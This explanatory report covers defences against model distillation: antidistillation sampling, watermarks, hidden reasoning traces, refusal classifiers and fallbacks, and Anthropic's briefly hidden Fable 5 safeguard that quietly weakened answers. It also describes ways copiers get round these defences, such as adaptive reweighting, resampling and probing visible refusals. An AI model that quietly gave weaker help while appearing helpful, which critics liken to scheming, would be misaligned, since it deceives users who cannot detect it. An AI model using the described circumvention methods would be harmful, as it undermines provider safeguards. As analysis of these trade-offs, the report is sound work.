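A student can still learn from a model's other outputs when the provider hides the trace. Kopiczko and colleagues found that students improved when trained on actions and summaries, and Allouah and colleagues found that students recovered some capability from the summaries that commercial models return. Allouah and colleagues also cite a method for training a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter a model's outputs so that students learn less from them but people can still use them. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less effective for illicit distillation without degrading legitimate customers' experience.

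Savani and colleagues proposed an important early method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. This method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make poor training material. The provider doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, as a stand-in.

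Let L be the student's loss on the tasks the copier cares about, and let θ be the student's weights. If the student takes a small training step on a response y to a task x, L changes roughly in proportion to ∇L(θ) · ∇ln p_θ(y | x). The value of the response to the copier is the size of the improvement, so

v(x, y) = −∇L(θ) · ∇ln p_θ(y | x).

The provider then makes valuable responses less likely:

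p_altered(y | x) ∝ p_teacher(y | x) × e^(−λ v(x, y)).

λ sets the strength of the defence, and at λ = 0 nothing changes. For example, suppose a teacher gives a clear explanation (value 1) 60% of the time and a cryptic one (value 0) 40% of the time. At λ = 1, it would give the clear explanation only about 36% of the time. Calculating this for whole responses would take far too long, so antidistillation sampling approximates it one token at a time.

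*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), by Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, reports that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. Few companies would accept that drop in the teacher's accuracy for every paying customer.

Allouah and colleagues found that the student's loss can be much smaller if the copier adapts. Earlier tests assumed that a student would give every response equal weight in training. A sensible copier would give useful responses more weight, and in their model the best way to do this is to multiply each response's weight by e^(η v(x, y)), where η sets how selective the copier is. This is the provider's formula with the sign reversed. If both sides measured value the same way and η equalled λ, the factors would cancel and the student would in effect learn from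 the unaltered teacher. In practice, the copier has a limited number of responses and its student differs from the provider's proxy, so it recovers only part of the loss.

The researchers used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. They also proposed a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the proxy student:

p_altered(y | x) ∝ p_teacher(y | x)^(1−γ) × p_proxy(y | x)^γ.

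This plays down responses that the teacher finds much more likely than the weaker model does, since these probably contain something the weaker model has yet to learn. The results on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, were as follows:

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, adapted weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
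| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the adapted student by about 5 points. Honest customers would therefore lose as much accuracy as the copier, and would wait nearly three times as long for their answers. The trade-off was better for the provider on MATH, where the teacher lost 0.6 points and the student 1.8, but these results were noisier. The adapted student also made no new requests and rewrote nothing, so a more determined copier could presumably recover more.

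The defences also make traces harder to read. Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score how easily a reader could check each step. Product-of-Experts did better than antidistillation sampling on both tests. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces without knowing which teacher produced them mostly agreed with Claude.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tried a different defence that deletes ten key sentences from each trace. It then let a copier ask the same questions repeatedly and choose among the answers. Against a strong setting of antidistillation sampling, this selection raised the accuracy of the copier's training traces from 36.6% to 71.8%, but the accuracy of the student trained on them rose only from 5.8% to 9.2% on MATH. Under the best attack on each defence, the student reached 11.9% with deleted sentences and 11.0% with antidistillation sampling. Each result comes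 from a single training run, so that difference is too small to mean much.

Other defences change the style of a trace. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its stylistic changes still hurt the performance of student models after a paraphrasing program called DIPPER rewrote the traces. DIPPER replaces words and reorders sentences, which leaves much of a text's structure in place. The result is modest because a copier could use a modern language model to rewrite the traces more thoroughly.

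All these experiments used small models, mostly on maths problems whose answers a program can check. A frontier provider already hides its traces, so it would have to apply such a method to the summaries, answers or tool calls that customers use. On present evidence, it looks hard to achieve Anthropic's aim of making outputs less useful to copiers without making them worse for anyone else.

### Watermarks that could reveal copying

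A watermark leaves the output useful for training but may make the copying detectable later. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers wouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference.

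Even a weak preference would be detectable in a long enough text. Suppose 52% of the student's tokens come from the favoured half, when chance would give 50%. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, that is 520 instead of the expected 500, a difference that could easily arise by chance, since the standard deviation is about 16. In 100,000 tokens, it is 52,000 instead of 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 158, so chance would be a very poor explanation. This assumes the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, but an investigator can generate as much text as the test needs.

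The "watermarks" that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned may be of this kind. A positive test would show that the student had learned from the teacher's text, but not who had collected it. Some of the text might have come from web pages where other people had posted it. A copier could also rewrite the text before training, which would weaken the signal. Still, a watermark that barely changes the output inconveniences honest users much less than the other measures do.

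### What users lose

When OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning, with o1-preview, the developer Simon Willison objected that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me". In the passage that Landymore quotes, he called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model had evaluated it. His complaint applies at least as well to models that now work through long tasks with little supervision.

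Withholding the full trace most directly harms debugging. If the insurance tool wrongly rejects a claim, the full trace might show that the model misread a date, and the developer could then fix how the program presents dates. A summary might show only that the model checked whether the policy was valid. The summary could also be wrong, and the developer would have no original to compare it with.

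An insurer may also have to explain a rejected claim to the customer or a regulator. It can show them the model's answer and the summary, but it can't check whether the hidden reasoning relied on something it shouldn't have, such as the customer's nationality. The full trace would give an auditor more evidence but wouldn't settle the question, because a model's written reasoning may omit something that influenced its answer.

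The encrypted blocks can be a problem for record-keeping. Anthropic warns that they may contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript. If a customer asks the insurer to delete her medical details, searching the readable text won't find any copies in the blocks. Deleting all the blocks from her conversations would be safest, but it would also remove the reasoning that any unfinished task depends on.

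Safety researchers outside the companies lose access to the reasoning traces of the most capable models. Landymore argued that this leaves OpenAI with more of the responsibility for aligning its models and makes it harder for people to test models by trying to break them. Outside researchers can still study open-weight models with visible traces, but the findings may not apply to a closed model that was trained differently.

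## How individual requests are checked, held or refused

Hiding the reasoning trace achieves little if a customer can get the model to write the same reasoning into its answer, so providers also check individual requests and outputs. One of these checks caused the refusal that the insurance developer received at the beginning.

### A refusal that looks like a success

When the developer's program sends a claim to Claude Opus 5.5 and requests a JSON record with a "reasoning" field, safety classifiers check the request and may also check the answer as the model generates it. According to The Tribune, Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts has two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design that the company built to stop jailbreaks. In that design, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious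 ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier's flags can be wrong fairly often, because they lead only to a second check.

In a made-up example, if the first stage flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the second classifier also needs 20 times as much computing power as the first, the two stages together need about twice as much per request as the first alone, while running the second on every request would need 20 times as much. Anthropic had reason to economise because an earlier classifier that read both sides of the conversation had more than halved successful jailbreaks by human testers but needed 50% more computing power.

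Text that doesn't come from the user can also set off a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A claim file about an accident in a virology laboratory might set off the biology check in a tool unrelated to biology.

If a classifier declines the request, the developer's program receives a response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The "stop_reason" field contains the word "refusal", and the "stop_details" field contains the category and a short explanation. If the model had not started to answer, the response contains no text.

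This format can cause problems for software that treats only errors as failures. A monitoring system that counts server errors will miss every refusal. If the insurer submits a night's claims as a batch, the API lists the refused ones as "succeeded", and a program that doesn't check for refusals might file blank records for them. Anthropic advises developers to check "stop_reason" and count refusals separately. It also warns them not to rely on the wording of the explanation, which can change, or assume that every refusal has a category.

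Even a program that does all this won't catch every refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that the model itself can decline in ordinary text, which arrives like any other answer. Invalid requests return an error, as do edited conversations under the rule that ties reasoning to its context. That rule is separate from the classifiers.

### The five categories

In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed four categories of refusal. By November it had added a fifth, "general_harms". The table combines the developer documentation with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and the similar page for Opus, which name the models that answer declined requests in Claude's apps.

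| Category | What the request could do | Documented fallback model | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | Opus 4.8 | No |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Opus 5, for requests to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help develop competing AI models | Opus 5, for requests to Opus 5.5 | Yes |
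| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the response | None | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Break another part of the usage policy | None named | No |

Only "reasoning_extraction" and "frontier_llm" concern copying or rivalry. The other three categories concern misuse.

None of the five covers the bulk collection of harmless answers, which the provider has to detect through account patterns.

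The extraction category covers prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning verbatim or to write its full chain of thought to an external output, and Anthropic blocks these. Users can still ask "why did you do that?" or have Claude walk through a code review. Claude then writes a new explanation, which may leave out false starts and doubts from the original reasoning.

### Before the answer or partway through

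Many applications stream a model's answer, showing the text as the model produces it. A classifier can decline a request before any text appears or partway through the answer. Checking the output as well as the request helps because an innocent-looking prompt can produce an answer the provider doesn't want to give.

A refusal before any output is easier to handle because there is nothing to clean up. A refusal mid-stream might leave the insurance tool with half a JSON record, with a decision but no amount. Anthropic tells developers to treat such output as incomplete and discard it. But if the tool was showing the text to a claims handler as it arrived, she may have read "approve" before the tool discarded it.

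Anthropic warns that later requests in the same conversation will also be refused unless the program removes or rephrases the turn that caused the refusal, or clears the history. Clearing the history loses little in a short exchange, but an agent that has worked for an hour could lose most of what it has found.

### Retrying on another model

Anthropic's usual remedy for a declined request is a fallback to another, often less capable, Claude model. Claude's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, their programs receive the refusal.

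With server-side fallback, the developer adds one setting to the request, and the API retries the request on the model Anthropic recommends for the category. The developer can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. An insurer that has tested its tool only on Opus 4.8 might prefer this, since Anthropic can change its recommendations. Either way, the response identifies the model that answered. Server-side fallback is still in beta and doesn't work for batches or for Claude Haiku 5.5.

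With client-side fallback, the developer's own software detects the refusal and sends a second request. Anthropic's programming libraries include code for this, and it works on any cloud platform that offers Claude.

If the API switches models partway through a streamed answer, the answer can contain text from both. The second model receives the text written so far and continues from there. If the program isn't streaming, the API drops the unfinished text and the second model starts from the beginning.

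When a flagged request falls back to another model, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour, provided that they also have fallback switched on. This spares the customer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. But if the flag was a mistake, the customer may get a weaker model for the rest of the task.

The new model usually also has no access to the first model's reasoning. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read the encrypted reasoning that Fable 5.1 produces, so if Opus 4.8 takes over halfway through a claim, it has the messages but not the reasoning behind them. When this happens, the restrictions on moving reasoning make the restrictions on requests more disruptive for honest customers.

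Fallback also fails if the second model has reached its rate limit, in which case the API returns the original refusal. A company that expects many refusals therefore has to reserve enough capacity on the second model, which it may otherwise hardly use.

### Why a request for reasoning has no fallback

Anthropic recommends no other model for "reasoning_extraction" and instead tells developers to change the prompt. The Opus help page likewise says the system blocks such requests outright. The Fable help page is less clear, because it lists distillation attempts among the requests that "may fall back" but names fallback models only for biology and cybersecurity.

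Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the exception, but it may be that fallback protects less well against copying than against hacking. Sending a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 reduces the risk because Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Fable. A weaker model's reasoning is also less valuable to a copier than Fable's, but it is still useful, and an automatic fallback would switch the copier to an older model, which Zhipu had to do itself.

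A fallback would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's limits on moving reasoning between models, because the API would pass a suspected extraction attempt and the conversation so far to a model with weaker safeguards.

An honest developer also needs a fallback less here. A security engineer who needs exploit code can't get it by rewording the request, so a second model that handles some of this work is useful, but the insurance developer can rename the field and ask for a short explanation of the decision. Without a fallback, however, a false positive stops the program completely until somebody changes it.

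### Charging for refusals

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that came before any output or count them against the customer's rate limits. According to KultureGeek, it began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September. Anthropic now charges for refusals before any output in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, and counts refusals in every category against rate limits. If a refusal comes mid-stream, the customer still pays for the input and the output that had already appeared.

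Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Under the old rule, a copier could try thousands of phrasings without paying for the failures or having them count against its allowance. Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them.

The charge itself is small for short prompts. The sample refusal in the documentation contains 412 input tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, it would cost about a fifth of a cent. A copier who sent 16,000 such requests, as many as in the July campaign against OpenAI, would pay

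16,000 × 412 × $5 / 1,000,000 ≈ $33

if the provider refused every one. If each request carried 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the bill would be $8,000. That is still affordable for a large company, so the rate limits may do more to slow a copier down than the price does.

Honest customers can pay more than once when a request is declined by mistake. If Fable 5.1 declines a biology question and Opus 5 answers it, the customer pays Fable's rate for the declined attempt and Opus's rate for the answer. Anthropic gives a credit so that the customer doesn't pay twice to store the conversation for reuse. If a program keeps sending a declined request to the same model, it will usually be refused each time, and the customer pays for every refusal in the three charged categories.

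Extra revenue seems an unlikely reason to charge for failed requests. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens in traffic from malicious networks. That traffic would have been worth far more than the charges. Whether the charge is fair depends on whether the false positive rates are as low as Anthropic believes.

### How OpenAI holds a response

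OpenAI's documented system relies more on repeated behaviour. OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk level. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

Before it takes such steps, OpenAI can hold a streamed response while it runs further checks. A pharmacist who asks about a toxin in an application built on GPT-5 might see nothing for a while and then get a normal answer. If the exchange fails the checks, no text appears. OpenAI suggests developers show a loading symbol so users don't think the application has frozen.

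This prevents cases like that of the claims handler, who reads half an answer before it disappears. But some users with legitimate questions have to wait, which could matter in a voice assistant or another application where people expect an immediate reply.

OpenAI also lets developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that distinguishes users without revealing their names. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it can block that user's identifier without restricting the rest of the developer's organisation. Identifiers are optional, but if a developer leaves them out, OpenAI may have to act against the whole organisation. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

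The documentation links these measures to particular subjects. OpenAI says it may currently block identifiers over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes delays in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, after which a response either continues or stays hidden. OpenAI adds that a notice about an extra check doesn't mean the company has found a violation.

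OpenAI's Astra has broader checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI warned that these may wrongly flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour by the model. They can slow or stop long tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. This difference makes some sense because there may be nobody available to review an API task, but it puts API developers at a disadvantage when the flag is wrong.

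OpenAI tells developers much less about extraction in its public guidance. It says that its classifiers and other protections against distillation now align more closely with its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. That could mean it holds suspicious requests in the same way, or only that it uses similar methods to detect them. OpenAI's two pages on held and blocked requests don't mention distillation.

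If OpenAI blocks a request by mistake, the developer may therefore find it harder to work out why. Anthropic's response would include "reasoning_extraction", which at least points to the offending part of the prompt. OpenAI asks customers with repeated problems to send its support staff the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID.

### What the stated error rates measure

Anthropic's main figure for extraction is a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. The Straits Times reports it alongside Anthropic's claim that the system is roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons. A false positive rate normally means the share of legitimate requests that a classifier wrongly flags. On that reading, fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could lead to a refusal. If Anthropic meant the share of flagged requests that were legitimate, fewer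 than one refusal in 1,000 would be a mistake. The first reading is more likely because it is standard, but the reported figure alone doesn't confirm it.

The number of false positives also depends on which requests Anthropic counted. A test on everyday chat messages would probably produce very few, because people rarely ask for a verbatim reasoning trace in ordinary chat, but a test on programs that ask for JSON might produce many more.

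Someone also has to decide which flagged requests were legitimate, which is especially difficult in biology. Anthropic says its false positive rates there are among the lowest, but it also says Fable's safeguards redirect a large fraction of dual-use biology queries, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. A vaccine researcher would probably call many of these redirects mistakes, while Anthropic may count them as correct because it designed the classifier to catch dual-use questions.

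Some filtering decisions are mistakes by any definition. Understanding AI reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the model's first days triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. This example shows how broad the early filters were and how quickly Anthropic can change them, but it can't establish an error rate. Anthropic updated the biology classifier again in August.

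A low rate per request can add up over a long task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, an agent that made 100 requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of meeting at least one. In practice, the flags wouldn't be independent. If the words that trigger the classifier are in the developer's standing instructions, they go out with every request, and the tool may fail nearly every time. Most other developers might never see a refusal. An average of 0.1% could therefore consist largely of a few customers whose products have stopped working.

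### Why most flags could be wrong

As with suspicious accounts, most flags on requests can be wrong if real extraction attempts are rare, even when the classifier is accurate. Let p be the share of requests that are extraction attempts, s the share of attempts that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it flags. The share of flagged requests that really are attempts is

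p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and that the classifier catches 99% of attempts and flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. Only the last figure is similar to one Anthropic has published. Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 are attempts, and the classifier catches 990 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 legitimate requests, so only about 9% of the 10,989 flagged requests are attempts.

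The result depends heavily on how common attempts are:

| Attempts among all requests | Attempts caught, per 10 million requests | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Anthropic hasn't published the share of requests that are extraction attempts, but it must vary a great deal, because attempts would be much more common at the peak of a large campaign than in a quiet week after a ban. As account controls remove copiers, a growing share of the classifier's remaining flags fall on honest customers, even though the classifier is no worse.

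In the 1-in-10,000 case, about ten of every eleven charges for requests refused as extraction would fall on legitimate requests. Anthropic's low false positive rate therefore doesn't show that the charges fall mainly on copiers, though each charge might be tiny and only one legitimate request in 1,000 would incur one.

If the classifier caught every attempt instead of 99%, the share of flags that were correct would still be about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that share to about 50%.

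A provider can also take the customer's history into account. Anthropic says it is working on this for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, by factoring in "a range of account trust signals". In the formula, this means using a different p for each kind of account. If 1 in 100 requests from new accounts with shared payment cards is an extraction attempt, a flag on one of them is probably right, whereas a flag on a hospital that has used Claude for two years is probably wrong. New customers with unusual but honest projects would benefit least.

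A provider can act on weak evidence if the consequence is mild. Holding a response for a few seconds seems reasonable when 9% of flags are correct, and refusing a single request may be reasonable too. Closing an account needs much better evidence, which a high number of flags won't necessarily provide. The insurance tool sends the same "reasoning" field with every claim, so it could be flagged thousands of times in a day because of one innocent design choice.

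## The restriction on help with building competing models

Anthropic doesn't want its best models to help competitors build theirs, so an engineer who only wants advice on training code, and never saves an output, can still receive a "frontier_llm" refusal. OpenAI and Google have similar rules in their contracts. In June 2026, Anthropic also built the rule into the safeguards of a new model, at first in a form that users couldn't see.

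### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI bars business customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. The May 2025 version of its services agreement makes two exceptions. Customers may train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, as long as they don't distribute or sell it, and they may use outputs to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. The August 2023 business terms (OpenAI, 2023) already contained the ban and the exception for classifiers. The consumer terms that took effect in January 2026 contain a similar ban.

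Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader. They forbid customers from using Claude to build any competing product or service, including training a competing model, and from helping anyone else do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it.

Read literally, the clauses would treat some typical cases as follows:

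| What the customer does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains an in-house model on outputs to sort insurance claims | Expressly allowed | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed unless it competes |
| Sells that model to other insurers | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed unless it competes |
| Trains a rival chatbot on outputs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
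| Uses the model's advice to debug a rival chatbot's training code | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The scope of the ban depends on the word "compete", which none of the clauses defines. A claims sorter probably doesn't compete with Claude today, but it might if Anthropic started selling one. The ban therefore widens as the provider adds products, and a start-up can't be sure that a permitted product will stay permitted.

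Some versions of the restriction are broader. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after Fable 5's release, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which list developing or training "any" AI or machine learning model among the forbidden ways of competing. The essay calls this absurdly broad. Read literally, the terms would forbid a student from using Claude to help train a handwriting classifier for homework, though a more sensible reading is that they cover only models that compete. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once banned using its services to develop any machine learning model, but the current rule for its API is much narrower.

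Providers have mostly enforced these rules by closing accounts. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking them. Suing for damages looks less promising, because the same terms exclude lost profits and limit what either side owes to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a rival spent $1 million on Claude in that period and built a product that cost Anthropic $100 million in sales, Anthropic could recover at most $1 million under the contract, unless the law overrode the limit. It could still ask a court to order the rival to stop.

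OpenAI's terms let it claim damages more broadly. A customer that breaks its restrictions can owe damages for indirect losses, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might well include deliberate copying. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that buys other people's transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have accepted one.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

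Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement, it said that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer any requests that classifiers flagged as being about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and that users would be told when this happened. Anthropic didn't mention a fourth restriction there, but described it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. When a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

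Anthropic revised the card two days later, but the original wording survives in quotations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a long passage that gives three examples of restricted work: building the systems that prepare and run pre-training, setting up training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

The passage also lists three ways to weaken the answers. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour.

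Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first number sounds tiny, but the second means that some customers would feel it a great deal. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would weaken

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their answers. If they were heavy users who sent ten times the average, it would still weaken 3%.

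Researchers found the passage within hours and protested loudly. Anthropic gave in late Wednesday evening, according to Understanding AI. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to Wired for making the wrong trade-off. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal.

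Anthropic (2026) lists this change among the corrections in its revised system card of 11 June. Anthropic now says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, but it no longer estimates how much traffic they affect.

### Why Anthropic wanted the rule

The system card traces the rule to a concern in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Even if Anthropic makes its own models safe, it may help other developers build equally dangerous ones sooner, and those developers may not have comparable safeguards. According to the report, rivals might distil Claude, learn from leaks or from studying the models, or benefit when Anthropic's success draws investment into AI and increases the supply of computing power.

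None of these involves a rival's engineer asking Claude for help. The original system card extended the worry to that case because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. Its argument was roughly this:

1. Fable can noticeably speed up work on frontier language models.
2. Some of the developers who would use it for this would build dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
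3. The terms of service won't stop them, because the developers Anthropic worries about most are also the most willing to break its terms.
4. Anthropic should therefore limit the help that Fable itself gives them.

The third step is convincing, given how many fraudulent accounts Anthropic has reported. The first is harder to judge. In the same system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, is not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and reports no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that AI could explain. These findings are compatible with the first step, since a tool can save an engineer a day a week without replacing her, though the blogger thezvi sees a tension in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But a rival can still use Opus 4.8, so the rule withholds only the extra help that Fable would give, and its benefit is modest if that help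 gives only a modest speed-up.

It is also unclear whether speeding up AI development makes the world less safe, as Anthropic admitted in February. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are advanced enough to teach researchers something but not yet very dangerous, and less time for safety practices, society and the law to adapt. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it might mean that very advanced AI arrives while training methods are relatively safe and before computer hardware becomes extremely plentiful.

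Limiting the help that a careless developer in an authoritarian state can get makes sense on either view, because it slows that developer without causing democracies to lose their lead. Slowing a careful American start-up or a university is harder to justify. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that its main target was foreign adversaries, whom terms of service and account bans do little to deter. But the rule as written covers a kind of work, regardless of who does it.

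Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy. If users can see when a safeguard acts, they can test which requests trigger it and look for ways around it, so a visible safeguard takes time to make robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, so the company could release Fable quickly and with very few false positives. In the same statement, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic called the choice to hide the safeguard a mistake.

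### What the critics objected to

Many critics' first objection was about trust. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He thought the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them and they were consistent with its principles. He asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of filter. Because he builds models for a living, he said, he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

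*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares a model under the hidden safeguard to the scheming AI that safety researchers worry about, one that appears to help its user while secretly pursuing another goal. The two would look much the same to the user, although the company would have chosen the safeguarded model's behaviour. The essay calls the precedent dangerous but doesn't accuse Anthropic of being a danger to humanity.

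Unreliable answers can also spoil research. A scientist might use code written by Fable to compare two training methods. If the safeguard weakens the code for only one method, she may publish the wrong conclusion, and repeating the experiment with the same code won't reveal the error. Anthropic said that Claude would still respond helpfully, and nobody has shown that the safeguard inserted bugs, but the scientist would have had no way to rule it out.

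People who work on AI safety had particular reason to worry, since training a model to be safer uses much the same techniques as training it to be more capable. The essay's writer asked many friends in the field whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none of them could tell. They hesitated to use Fable at all, so the rule was discouraging some safety research even though Anthropic had justified it on safety grounds.

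Other critics doubted the motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its top model for its own frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

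Howard's objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development in general, because Anthropic is one of the companies leading that development. It has less force if the aim is to deny help to developers with weak safeguards. But then one would expect Anthropic to exempt rivals with good safeguards, and the system card mentions no exemptions. Like the wider ban on competing models, the rule fits the commercial motive at least as well as the safety argument.

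Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. The restriction's stated target was much narrower, so a correctly working safeguard should not have affected most such research. His complaint was fairer as a prediction that there would be false positives and that a few companies would decide which research gets the best tools.

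Making the safeguard visible satisfied some of these critics. thezvi reports that Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and that Ball considered Fable's remaining restrictions crude but basically necessary. In an update to his post at Interconnects, Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust.

Willison was glad the secrecy ended, but thought it would be much better if Anthropic dropped the whole category. He had found the justification, with its talk of AI systems improving themselves, "pretty science-fiction". thezvi considers it reasonable for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competitors, whether for safety reasons, business reasons or both. He adds that Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unrestricted Fable, so it is fair to compare the restricted version with having only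 Opus 4.8.

If Anthropic dropped the category, as Willison wants, it would still have its contract, account bans and separate classifier for extraction, but it would lose a way to withhold Fable's help from rivals it hasn't identified. How useful that is depends on how much faster Fable makes frontier development than Opus does. Anthropic is well placed to measure the difference and could publish it.

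### Visible and hidden restrictions compared

When refusals are visible, a determined rival learns from a single request whether the classifier flagged it, and can use that to choose the next one. Many automated jailbreaks work this way, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains, and returning a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal gives them much less information.

Suppose, as an illustration, that Fable completes 80% of a certain kind of task at full strength and 60% when weakened. A tester would need to grade about 80 tasks from each version to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Even then, the tester would learn only that something was wrong with Fable's performance on that kind of task, not which requests had triggered the safeguard.

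Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long secrecy would work. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that somebody who has never seen Fable's full-strength answers may not recognise the weaker ones. Both have a point, but a large company can afford to test for weakened answers, and a doctoral student usually can't. Secrecy would therefore be least effective against the rivals Anthropic most wanted to stop.

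Hidden weakening could do more damage than refusal to a copier who collects outputs as training data. A copier who is refused loses little and knows to look elsewhere, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards got in its way. A weakened answer might go into the training set and make the student model worse. Copiers who test their data would catch many of the bad answers in maths and coding, but fewer in work such as research planning.

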